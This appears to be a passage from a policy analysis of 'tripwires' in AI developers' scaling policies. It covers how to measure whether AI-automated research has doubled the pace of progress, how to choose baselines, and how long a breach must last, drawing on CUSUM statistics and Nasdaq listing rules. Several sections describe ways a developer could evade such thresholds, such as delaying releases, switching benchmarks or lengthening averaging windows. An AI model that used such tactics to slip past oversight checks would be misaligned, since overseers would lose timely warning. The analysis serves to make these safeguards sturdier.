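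The published figures are logarithms of perplexity on OpenAI's own test data. According to overfeed.news' summary of the announcement, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since got below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in 2026.

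This is probably the most precise of the metrics, because a developer can average over an enormous amount of text. The main obstacle for outsiders is rounding. From GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the model at 0.76, the figure fell by very roughly 0.04 a year. At 1.8 times that rate it would fall by 0.072 a year, and at 2.2 times by 0.088. Rounding to two decimal places can make the difference between two scores wrong by up to 0.01, so even with the public figures, outsiders could tell the two rates apart in about eight months. OpenAI should be able to do so sooner with its unrounded figures.

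A precise metric is of limited use if it misses much of the progress. Perplexity does not capture what a model gains from reasoning before it answers, or most of what developers add after the main training run. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same underlying perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the record for all open-weight models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the leading closed models are similar, which Ivanov does not assume, the progress that perplexity misses could nearly triple in speed, doubling the overall pace, without any change in the perplexity trend.

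Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, raised related objections, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). He argued that perplexity is a poor measure of a model's full abilities, that developers can game it, and that relying on it might push them towards training methods it doesn't measure. Anthropic prefers to compare several metrics at once. That makes gaming harder, but a tripwire then needs a rule for what to do when the metrics give conflicting results.

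Equal drops in perplexity may also not be equally important. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as perplexity falls from 0.70 to 0.68, a quarter of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A developer could pass through that range at an ordinary pace without setting off a rate trigger.

### From agent-workdays to an 81-fold gain

OpenAI also counts how much work its AI agents do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. The figure comes from a post that Willison (2026) identifies as *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI's word was "effort", which is not the same as output. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours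 still needed a person to step in at least once.

A developer could probably distinguish a ratio of 1.8 from one of 2.2 within days, because it has logs of its agents' work. But the count measures inputs to research, so OpenAI could double it by running twice as many agents on work of little value. Costs already vary widely, from about $600 a day for the median researcher to more than $7,000 for the heaviest users.

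Such inputs are far from a direct measure of the pace of progress, as Anthropic's footnote shows. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, two years of progress fit into one, and the gain is 81-fold. Because gains multiply from year to year, an 18-fold gain would be twice the usual yearly multiple but only about 1.3 times the speed. Distinguishing 1.8 times the baseline speed from 2.2 times therefore means distinguishing a 52-fold yearly gain from one of about 126-fold.

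Suppose AI speeds up only the research, while computing power still triples each year. Algorithms must then improve by the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To triple that speed, Anthropic would need the equivalent of nine times the labour.

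If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would be √2, or about 1.4, times as fast under the same model. The total yearly gain would rise from ninefold to about 14-fold, making overall progress 1.2 times as fast as the baseline. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report that its researchers had become twice as productive while the pace of progress remained far below its threshold.

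Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold gain in labour at first, and perhaps a tenfold gain after several months, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is consistent with a doubling, though self-reports are weak evidence. Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which is a guess. If computing power matters more, even a tenfold gain in labour might not double the pace.

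The same model gives a rough estimate of how much OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would speed up progress. If every agent-workday were as useful as a human one, total labour would be 4.1 times human labour alone, and algorithms would improve about twice as fast. With computing power growing as before, overall progress would be about 1.5 times the baseline. The true figure is probably lower, because many agent-workdays are presumably worth less than a human one.

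### Which baseline?

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these errors. The Epoch record rose by 15 points in the year to June 2026. That is 2.5 times the rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a tripwire set at twice the baseline would have fired. But it is only 1.1 times the reasoning era's rate of 14 points a year, which is well below the threshold.

A developer can fix the baseline to named years, as Anthropic did with 2018–2024. Anyone can then check the dates, and later acceleration cannot change them. But good data may not exist for those years. Epoch's acceleration study took the index back only to March 2022, and even that required an earlier estimate for GPT-3.5. Past scores can also change. Epoch's own tables list Gemini 3 Pro at both 153.1 and 154.0, a difference equal to more than three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. A developer using fixed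 years should also fix the version of the data.

A rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous three years, always uses recent data and adjusts when the technology changes. But it also rises as progress accelerates, which makes the acceleration harder to detect. In the following invented case, progress runs at a steady rate of 10 until year 1 and then gets 40 per cent faster every year.

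| Year | Rate of progress | Compared with year 1 | Compared with the previous year | Compared with the average of the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 1.96 | 1.40 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 27.4 | **2.74** | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 38.4 | **3.84** | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 53.8 | **5.38** | 1.40 | 1.89 |

With the fixed baseline, a twofold tripwire fires in year 4. With either rolling baseline it never fires, however long the acceleration continues, even though progress in year 6 is more than five times as fast as in year 1. To trigger it, the pace would have to grow by more than about 45 per cent a year if the baseline is a three-year average, or double every year if the baseline is the previous year.

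The fastest past rate has the same weakness if it includes recent years, because in a steady acceleration the fastest year so far is always the last one. Anthropic avoids this by counting only progress made without significant AI contributions, which stops the baseline from rising once AI begins to help. Someone must still decide when that was. If AI's help became significant at the start of year 3, the fastest unaided rate is 14, the threshold is 28, and the tripwire fires in year 5. If Anthropic placed the change a year later, the threshold would be 39.2, just above the rate in year 5, and the tripwire would fire only in year 6. (This ignores the requirement that the baseline cover three model generations.)

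Anthropic's other baseline, the rate it would expect without AI's help, accounts for a surge in chip purchases. But nobody can observe that rate, and a higher estimate makes the tripwire harder to reach. Named years seem better for the main test because they leave less to argue about. They also make the tripwire more likely to fire for reasons unrelated to automation, so they need a separate test of the cause.

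### Was it automation?

Anthropic's test is whether it is "plausible" that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or greater general productivity. The obvious method is to estimate how much those other inputs should have added and see what remains. METR's evaluators had data on training compute, headcount and AI use at Anthropic. They guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. The assessment cited no decisive evidence on the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

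Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but less informative. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample and the wording of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A developer could learn more by withholding its newest model from some randomly chosen projects for a few months and comparing the results. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research, which will create a small comparison of this sort, though two weeks is probably too short to show much. Even a good experiment would measure the productivity of projects rather than the overall pace of progress.

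Comparing companies can also suggest a cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, and that Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This is a serious alternative explanation, and a year of noisy data cannot rule it out. OpenAI's report of a steep fall in perplexity in 2026 counts somewhat against it, because the fall suggests a second acceleration at OpenAI, though on a different measure.

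A developer that wanted to avoid its threshold could use this argument. Late adoption of reasoning training would not make automation implausible, so it should not defeat the test by itself. But Anthropic also requires that the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration. A company could concede that AI had helped but claim that most of the speed-up was a one-off gain that would soon level out, and nobody could refute this until the next few models came out.

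A company could also divide the speed-up by cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. With the same share and a measured rate of 2.2, AI's part would be 1.96, still short of doubling. This would misread Anthropic's wording, which requires only that the total double and that AI account for much of the increase. But the mistake is easy to make, and "general productivity" is vague enough that a company could count some of the help its researchers get from AI as that.

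Anthropic would find it awkward now to argue that something other than automation explains the recent acceleration, since Amodei has said publicly that AI's growing ability to build its successors is the primary cause. Another developer might not have said this. It would be safer to presume that automation is the cause once the measured rate has doubled, and to require the developer to show from its computing and staffing records that something else explains the increase.

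## How long should a breach last before it counts?

A duration condition makes false alarms rarer but slows the response to a real breach. A developer can calculate both effects by making a few assumptions.

### Several high readings in a row

Suppose that each reading exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, and that the tripwire fires after k high readings in a row. A low reading sends the count back to zero, so the readings amount to repeated attempts at an unbroken run, each succeeding with probability pᵏ. Every failed attempt ends in exactly one low reading. The average number of low readings before the first success is therefore (1 − pᵏ)/pᵏ, which follows from a proof in an appendix to *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026). Low readings make up a fraction 1 − p of all readings on average, so dividing by 1 − p gives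 the expected total:

readings until the tripwire fires = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) × pᵏ)

Suppose a developer takes monthly readings, and 10 per cent of them exceed the threshold even though the true pace is below it. Acting on a single high reading would produce a false alarm every 10 months on average, while waiting for three in a row would produce one every 1,110 months, or about 92 years. Now suppose the breach is real and each reading has an 80 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. Waiting for three in a row would raise the average time to detect the breach from 1.25 months to about 4.8.

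| High readings needed in a row | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within five years | Average wait after a real breach | Baseline months of progress in that wait, at twice the pace | The same, at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | over 99% | 1.25 months | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 110 months | 42% | 2.8 months | 5.6 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,110 months | 5% | 4.8 months | 9.5 | 24 |
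| 4 | 11,110 months | 0.5% | 7.2 months | 14 | 36 |
| 6 | 1.1 million months | under 0.01% | 14 months | 28 | 70 |

The average time to a false alarm can be misleading, because the first one often comes much earlier. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), a study of heart patients, describes an alarm that goes off falsely once in 180 measurements on average but has a 28 per cent chance of doing so within the first 60. Requiring two breaching readings in a row gives an average of more than nine years between false alarms, but a 42 per cent chance of one within five years. The average wait after a real breach can also be misleading, because some waits are much longer. If the tripwire requires three breaching readings in a row, there is an 18 per cent chance that it still has not fired after six months.

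The formula gives the wait in readings, so the wait in months depends on how often the developer takes them. On Davidson's schedule of one reading every two months, three in a row would take 9.5 months on average. If Anthropic required three in a row and took a reading only for each risk report, every three to six months, the average wait would be 14 to 29 months.

The wait also depends on how far the true pace is above the threshold. If the pace is so high that every reading is above the threshold, three high readings in a row take three months. If the pace is exactly at the threshold and errors are equally likely in either direction, each reading has a 50 per cent chance of being high, and three in a row take 14 months on average. Engineers who design factory alarms often assume that requiring a run of high readings delays all alarms equally, which Adnan (2013) calls a misconception in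 *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*.

### Progress during the wait

At five times the baseline pace, about 24 baseline months of progress occur during an average wait of 4.8 months, compared with about 9.5 at twice the baseline pace. If a single reading were enough to trigger the tripwire, the figures would be about 6 and 2.5. The duration condition therefore accounts for most of the progress that occurs before the tripwire fires.

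*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* uses the same conversion to estimate that about three years' worth of progress could pass before OpenAI's clause applied. It takes "several months" to mean six, and assumes that the pace jumps to five times the old rate and stays there. Six months at that pace is 30 baseline months, or two and a half years, which the post rounds up to three. In OpenAI's terms, with one generation every four weeks, those six months would produce about six and a half generations.

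A sudden jump is the assumption most favourable to OpenAI. If the pace instead rose steadily from one to five times the old rate over three months, another nine baseline months would pass before the six months began, for a total of 39. The author also expects the pace to keep rising to ten or twenty times the old rate, which would add much more. But if "several" means three, only 15 baseline months would pass after the jump. The wait could be even shorter if OpenAI may act on a forecast that the pace will last, as the word "sustainably" arguably allows. Three years is a reasonable estimate under the stricter reading of the clause, but other estimates are defensible.

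The estimate also assumes that OpenAI can measure the pace without error. If OpenAI required six high monthly readings in a row, and each had an 80 per cent chance of showing the breach, the average wait would be 14 months, equal to 70 months of progress at the old rate. If the pace stayed at exactly five times the old rate, as the estimate assumes, each reading would have only about a 50 per cent chance of being high, and six in a row would take 126 months on average. OpenAI would presumably use its judgement long before then. But if a critic persuaded the company to replace "several months" with "six consecutive monthly readings", the clause could become clearer but much weaker.

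### Errors that repeat

The table's very long times between false alarms depend on errors being independent. If the same error affects every reading, waiting does not remove it.

In two industrial accidents in 2005, more readings from the same instrument would not have revealed the danger. At the Buncefield oil terminal in England, the gauge on a fuel tank stopped registering the rising level, so the measured level never reached the alarm limit. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded. At BP's Texas City refinery, an indicator showed the level in a tower falling while the tower was overfilling, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. Adnan cites both accidents as failures of alarm systems.

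A benchmark can fail in the same way. A nearly saturated one will show slow progress every month, and one whose answers have leaked into the training data may show fast progress every month. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every reading high, and that random errors bring the overall rate of false high readings to 10 per cent. The chance that three given readings are all falsely high is then just over 5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if all errors were independent. Requiring ten high readings instead of three would not bring the chance below 5 per cent, because the flaw would affect all ten.

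Errors that last only a few months cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose 10 per cent of readings are still falsely high, but each false high has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, as might happen if each reading summarised the previous six months. Three false highs in a row would then occur about every 69 months instead of every 1,110.

Hospital data suggest that such persistence is common. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that in an intensive care unit, delaying alarms by 14 seconds cut false alarms by 50 per cent, and delaying them by 19 seconds cut them by 67 per cent. The extra five seconds removed only a third of the remaining false alarms. If the errors had been independent from one second to the next, hardly any false alarms would have lasted 14 seconds. The figures fit a roughly 95 per cent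 chance that a false reading will still be false a second later.

A developer that watches many metrics also has more chances of a false alarm. With five independent metrics, each falsely high in 10 per cent of months, at least one will be falsely high in 41 per cent of months. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) gives an extreme case from simulations of a network with 20 possible connections, each checked in 151 overlapping windows. The alarm threshold gave a false result in only about 1 per cent of single tests, yet 90 per cent of the simulations in which nothing changed produced a false alarm. A higher threshold and a longer required run reduced this to 10 per cent. But the strictest rule missed 18 of 40 real changes within the time simulated, while the loosest missed none.

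A developer that suspects a repeating error should therefore add a different kind of measurement, such as a benchmark that other people built from new tasks, rather than run the old one for more months. It should also check that the second measurement works. The tank at Buncefield had a separate high-level switch, which also failed.

### Cumulative-sum detection

Counting high readings ignores their size, so a reading of 2.01 times the baseline counts as much as one of 5 times the baseline. Cumulative-sum detection (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, also uses the size of each excess. The developer subtracts a fixed reference value from each reading and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The tripwire fires when the total reaches a limit.

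*Beyond boundaries* (2024) sets out the general version, in which each reading adds the logarithm of the ratio between how probable the reading would be after the change and how probable it would be before. If errors follow the same bell curve before and after, this amounts to subtracting the midpoint between the old and new levels from each reading and then rescaling. A lecture by Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the same rule for the reference value. Lowering the reference value improves detection of small changes but slows the reaction to large ones.

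Suppose a developer considers 1.5 times the baseline acceptable and wants to detect 2.5 times the baseline quickly. The reference value is then 2, the midpoint, and the developer might set the limit at 1. If the monthly readings are 2.3, 2.5, 1.9 and 2.6, the running total goes from 0.3 to 0.8, 0.7 and 1.3, and the tripwire fires in the fourth month. If the tripwire instead required three readings in a row above 2, the third month would have reset the count, and the tripwire could not fire before the sixth. With the running total, a first reading of 5 would add 3 and fire the tripwire at once.

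Each month's excess over 2 is the progress, in baseline months, beyond what twice the baseline pace would have produced. With a limit of 1, the developer lets about one baseline month of this extra progress build up before acting.

The next table compares the methods, assuming that errors in the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 times the baseline rate. A single month's reading is probably noisier than that, since METR's estimate for Anthropic was nearly as uncertain even with a year of data. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

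| True pace (multiple of baseline) | Average months until one high reading | Average months until three in a row | Average months until CUSUM fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (any alarm is false) | 9.5 | 950 | 2,700 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 14 | 13 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In this example, CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than requiring three readings in a row above the threshold, and it detects real breaches sooner. The advantage is greatest for large breaches, because the three-reading rule always takes at least three months. At exactly twice the baseline, both methods take more than a year on average to detect the breach, because half the readings fall below the threshold.

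*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) compared methods with the same minimum average time between false alarms. It judged each by its average delay in the worst case, when the change begins at the time, and after the readings, that delay detection most. Lorden showed that as false alarms become very rare, no method can have a substantially shorter delay than CUSUM. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard, even when false alarms are not rare.

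Lorden's result also shows that the delay is approximately the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the average amount of evidence in each reading after the change. In the example, when the true pace is 2.5, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 0.7 months to the delay. Requiring three high readings in a row instead of two also makes false alarms about ten times rarer, but adds 1.4 months.

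The proofs assume independent readings, known error distributions and a sudden change to a steady new level. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) adds that Lorden's worst case is a pessimistic measure of delay. An acceleration in AI could well start small and keep growing, and *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) adapts CUSUM to changes of this kind. The method compares each reading with the size the change should have reached by then. Using it for AI would require specifying in advance how fast the acceleration would grow, and nobody knows that well enough to write it into a policy.

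CUSUM is more vulnerable than a required run to one very wrong reading. In the example, a single false reading of 3 would fire the tripwire, as would a one-off jump in progress that was over within a month. The developer could cap the amount any reading adds to the total at 0.6, so that at least two readings would always be needed. This would delay the tripwire by a month when the breach is large, which seems reasonable if the response is a halt. CUSUM does not help with repeating errors either. A flawed benchmark that shows 2.2 every month adds 0.2 each time and fires the tripwire in the fifth month.

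Hospitals already use the idea behind this method. Some Philips patient monitors have a "Smart Alarm Delay" that depends on both how far and how long a measurement has been past its limit, according to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*. A developer could write the rule in a scaling policy in one sentence: "We will add up each month's excess over twice the baseline, never letting the total fall below zero, and respond when it reaches 1."

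### Choosing the duration

A higher threshold calls for a shorter wait. A developer can calculate the wait by dividing the amount of progress it will accept before responding by the pace at the threshold. If it would accept six months of progress at the baseline pace, it can wait three months when the threshold is twice that pace, but only about five weeks when it is five times. OpenAI and Anthropic currently do the reverse, since OpenAI has the higher threshold and waits "several months", while Anthropic has the lower one and no duration condition.

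OpenAI justifies its threshold by saying that a major acceleration could make new capabilities and risks emerge too quickly for its current oversight practices to identify and reduce them. This is also a reason not to wait long, because the danger begins with the acceleration. OpenAI may reasonably want to exclude one-off jumps, but a second or third fast generation would probably be enough for that. Ordinary measurement error is also less of a concern at this level, because it would rarely make a pace of one or two times the baseline look like five times.

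Raising the threshold also delays the alarm. In one of Adnan's simulated examples, which required no run of high readings, raising the threshold from 3 to 5 units increased the average delay from 2.2 readings to 14. A developer that sets a high threshold to avoid false alarms, then adds a long duration condition for the same reason, delays the alarm twice. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), on alarms for business processes, treats the threshold and the number of consecutive high readings as settings to choose together.

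The right wait also depends on how noisy the metric is. *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* (Naghoosi, 2011) reports that industry standards for factory alarms recommend delays of 15 seconds for flow and pressure but 60 seconds for temperature and level. Naghoosi adds that even these rules are not always best, because every measurement has its own history of errors. By Lorden's formula, if errors follow a bell curve, halving the error cuts the delay to about a quarter, until the delay approaches its minimum of one reading. A developer with a precise metric such as perplexity might therefore need only one or two readings. A developer that relies on a few model releases a year might need several, and should then consider a lower threshold to make up for the delay.

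The harm a false alarm does also matters. Besides the direct harm from an unnecessary response, people stop reacting to alarms they think are unreliable. For that reason, the hospital trial in *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification* used a 30-second delay before the system paged a nurse. A needless halt could set an AI company's work back by months, whereas tighter security would still be useful after a false alarm.

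The figures in the first table allow a rough comparison of these harms for a developer that expects a real breach about once every two years. Requiring two high readings in a row instead of one prevents about 0.09 false alarms a month and delays the response to each real breach by 1.6 months. That is worthwhile if a false alarm does more harm than about three weeks of undetected breach. Requiring three instead of two prevents only about 0.008 more false alarms a month and delays each response by another two months, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least as much harm as about ten months of undetected breach.

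Requiring a second, confirming reading is therefore easy to justify for most responses, but a third is hard to justify even for a halt, unless the developer thinks real breaches happen much less often than once every two years. If errors tend to persist from month to month, a third reading prevents more false alarms, but a different metric would probably prevent even more and take less time.

People who design alarms usually fix an acceptable rate of false alarms and then minimise the delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, considers fixing the delay and then minimising false alarms. This seems better for an AI tripwire, because the harm from a late response could be irreversible, while a developer can usually resume work after a false alarm. But the average delay may be the wrong thing to fix. *Detecting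 an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may not suit cases where detection after a certain time is as bad as no detection. If a developer believes it has six months to act, it should ask how likely the tripwire is to fire within six months. If the tripwire requires three monthly readings in a row to show a breach, and each reading has an 80 per cent chance of catching it, the tripwire has an 82 per cent chance of firing in that time. Requiring only two in a row raises the chance to about 97 per cent.

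## Should the condition be a run of readings, a count or an average?

Three high readings in a row is only one way to define a lasting breach. A developer could also count high readings, average them, add up their excess over the threshold, or look only at the last reading of each quarter. Suppose its threshold is twice the baseline pace, and its monthly readings for a year, as multiples of the baseline, are:

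2.3, 2.4, 1.9, 2.5, 2.6, 1.9, 2.4, 2.5, 1.9, 2.6, 2.5, 1.9

The average is 2.28 and eight of the twelve readings exceed 2.0, so most people would probably agree that this developer had crossed its threshold. However, two of the five forms of the condition would never fire.

| Form | The tripwire fires when | Result | What a developer needs to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The last reading of a quarter exceeds 2.0 | Never fires | Four low readings a year, on known dates |
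| Run | Three readings in a row exceed 2.0 | Never fires | One low reading in every three |
| Count | Two of any three consecutive readings exceed 2.0 | Fires in month 2 | Two low readings in every three |
| Moving average | The average of the latest three readings exceeds 2.0 | Fires in month 3 | A reading low enough to cancel out the high ones |
| Cumulative total | The running total of excesses over 2.0, never below zero, reaches 1 | Fires in month 4 | An average pace of about 2.0 or less |

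The cumulative total uses the CUSUM method, with the reference value set at the threshold. It goes from 0.3 to 0.7, then to 0.6, and then to 1.1.

### Honest errors and delayed releases

The run's one advantage is that it rarely fires by mistake. Suppose errors in the monthly readings are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the true pace is 1.5, the chance that three given readings will falsely meet the condition is 0.1 per cent for the run, 3.1 per cent for the count and 1.5 per cent for the average. But if the true pace is 2.5, the run has a 28 per cent chance of missing the breach in those three readings, compared with 3.1 per cent for the count and 1.5 per cent for the average. The average does better than the count on both measures because it uses the size of each reading.

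But a developer can easily break a run by holding back a finished model for a month. It can also get around a snapshot just by moving a release from the last month of one quarter to the first month of the next.

The developer can evade the count with a little more effort, by delaying some of its releases at the start of each quarter by a month. The first three readings then change from 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 to 1.9, 2.8 and 1.9. Only one reading in any three exceeds 2.0, so the count never fires, although the year's progress is unchanged. The moving average still fires in month 3, and the cumulative total fires in month 5 instead of month 4.

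A developer can keep an average below the threshold more easily by lengthening the window than by lowering a single reading. After readings of 2.3 and 2.4, it would need a third reading of 1.3 or less to keep the three-month average from exceeding 2.0, which would be hard to get without a long delay or a real slowdown. But if the clause mentions only "average progress", the developer can choose a longer window. If the six months before this series had run at 1.4 times the baseline, the 18-month average would be 1.99, and the tripwire would not fire. A long window also lets slow months offset later fast ones. Nine months at 1.5 followed by three at 3.5 give a yearly average of exactly 2.0, which does not exceed the threshold.

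With the cumulative total, slow months don't offset later fast ones, because the total never falls below zero. In the last example, the total would stay at zero for nine months and the tripwire would fire in the tenth. A developer can still manipulate the readings themselves, and has some extra room to do so if the clause caps what one month can add. With a cap of 0.6, a developer could make one enormous release every seven months, with readings of 1.9 in between, and the total would never reach 1.

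A developer that controls its own release dates should therefore prefer the cumulative total, or a moving average over a few months if it wants something easier to explain. Only the snapshot is a worse choice than the run, yet a phrase like "three consecutive months" most naturally means a run.

### Nasdaq's 30 days below a dollar

The Nasdaq stock exchange uses a run in its minimum share price rule. A company breaches the rule if its closing bid price, the highest price buyers are offering at the end of the day, is below $1.00 for 30 consecutive business days. A single close at $1.00 or more restarts the count, so a share could close below $1.00 on 29 of every 30 business days without a breach.

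Once in breach, the company has 180 calendar days to recover, which normally means its shares must close at $1.00 or more for ten business days in a row. Some companies can get another 180 days, and an appeal panel can add up to 180 more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve changes to Nasdaq's rules, noted in its *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) that a company's shares could keep trading for up to 540 days while it was in breach.

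The long run is meant to spare companies whose shares have dipped only briefly. Nasdaq recently proposed another 30-day test. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2026), a traders' association defended the test as "a meaningful persistence requirement" that separates lasting decline from temporary volatility, and Nasdaq agreed.

Struggling companies raised their share price back above a dollar with reverse stock splits. In a reverse split, a company merges its shares, so that someone with ten shares worth 50 cents each now has one worth $5, but the company is worth no more than before. Some companies did this repeatedly, and Nasdaq expected them to "continue oscillating between compliance and non-compliance".

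In April 2020 the SEC let Nasdaq refuse any recovery period to certain companies whose share price fell below a dollar. The rule covered companies that had merged their shares through reverse splits with a combined ratio of 250 to 1 or more within two years. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Modify the Delisting Process* (2020) gives the example of a 25-to-1 reverse split followed by a 10-to-1 reverse split. A company could stay under this limit with two 15-to-1 reverse splits, which combine to 225 to 1. Nasdaq later told the SEC that it had continued to see companies carry out repeated reverse splits.

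It then tightened the rule twice more. Since October 2024, if a company's split causes it to fail another listing requirement, such as the minimum number of shares in public hands, the company must meet both requirements before it counts as recovered. Since January 2025, a company that falls into breach within a year of a reverse split of any size has had no recovery period, although it can still appeal. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) adopted a similar one-year limit and a limit of 200 to 1 on reverse splits over two years, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

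The 2020 limit probably did not end the practice, since Nasdaq itself said so when it asked for a stricter one. It is harder to tell whether the 2025 limit has worked. Companies worldwide carried out a record 288 reverse splits in the first ten months of 2025, according to Reuters' *Record reverse splits expose growing divide between small caps and megacaps* (2025), but that figure covers all exchanges and includes companies splitting for the first time. *Reverse Stock Splits*, a dissertation, found mixed evidence that Nasdaq's earlier change to the minimum-bid rule, in 2001, affected either splits or delistings.

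A company can also get around the 2025 limit by making one much larger split. When a commenter objected that the limit ignored whether the company had been meeting the one-dollar rule when it split its shares, Nasdaq replied that a company can choose a ratio high enough to keep its price above a dollar for a year, and that one whose price still falls below a dollar is probably in serious trouble. *An examination of the survivability of reverse stock splits* gives this some support. It covered 810 reverse splits from 1995 to 2006 and found that companies often fail fairly soon after splitting. But some biotechnology companies have volatile share prices and need to raise money often, and their defenders told the SEC that a low price may be a poor guide to their value.

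Nasdaq's most promising answer to reverse splits was to measure the total value of a company's listed shares instead of the price of each share. In July 2026 the SEC approved a rule under which Nasdaq would suspend a company whose listed shares were worth less than $5 million in total for 30 consecutive business days. A reverse split cannot lift a company above that threshold, because it raises the price of each share by reducing the number of shares. A week later, a coalition of small companies and one listed company gave notice that they would take the matter to the full Commission. That notice automatically put the rule on hold, according to Goodwin's *SEC Stay Puts Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Listing Standard on Hold* (2026), so there is no evidence yet of how the rule would work in practice.

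Opponents of the $5 million rule feared that traders would push a company's value below the limit on purpose. Nasdaq replied that the opponents had offered no evidence of this, that such manipulation is illegal, and that exchanges already have many price-based rules with the same supposed weakness. A 30-day run should at least make manipulation expensive, since traders would have to keep the value down every day. The SEC recorded that Nasdaq had earlier proposed, then dropped, a ten-day test at the same level for companies already failing certain other requirements.

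An AI developer could do something similar to a reverse split by changing its metric. If it switched to a benchmark on which its models improved more slowly, its readings would fall even though its research had not slowed. To prevent this, a developer could promise to report both metrics for a year after the switch and to count a breach on either.

In other respects a run suits Nasdaq better than it would suit an AI developer. The market sets a company's share price every day, so the company can't simply choose to close above a dollar once, whereas an AI developer can often choose whether a month's reading includes its best model. Nasdaq also knows the closing price to the cent, so its 30-day run only has to allow for real price changes, while a developer's would also have to allow for measurement error.

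Nasdaq also waits less time when the price is lower. A company whose shares close at 10 cents or less for ten business days in a row now faces immediate suspension. Until the SEC approved the change in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2025), this test applied only to companies already in breach of the one-dollar rule, so a share that collapsed from above a dollar to a few cents had to go through the 30-day run first. OpenAI's clause has the same flaw if "several months" must pass no matter how far the speed exceeds five times the old one.

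NYSE American, a smaller exchange, will go further and suspend a company after a single close below 25 cents. The SEC approved the rule in August 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027, partly to give companies time to raise their share price, including by reverse splits, according to Pryor Cashman's *NYSE American’s Proposed $0.25 Floor Price Approved By SEC* (2026). One reading is enough when the measurement is exact and the threshold is far below a normal price. A developer with a noisy metric could act on a single reading only if the threshold were so high that measurement error would be unlikely to explain a reading above it.

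### Twenty days out of thirty

Many convertible bonds use a count instead of a run. A convertible bond is a loan to a company that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price, called the conversion price. The company can often repay the loan early once its shares have risen far enough above that price, which pushes lenders to take shares instead.

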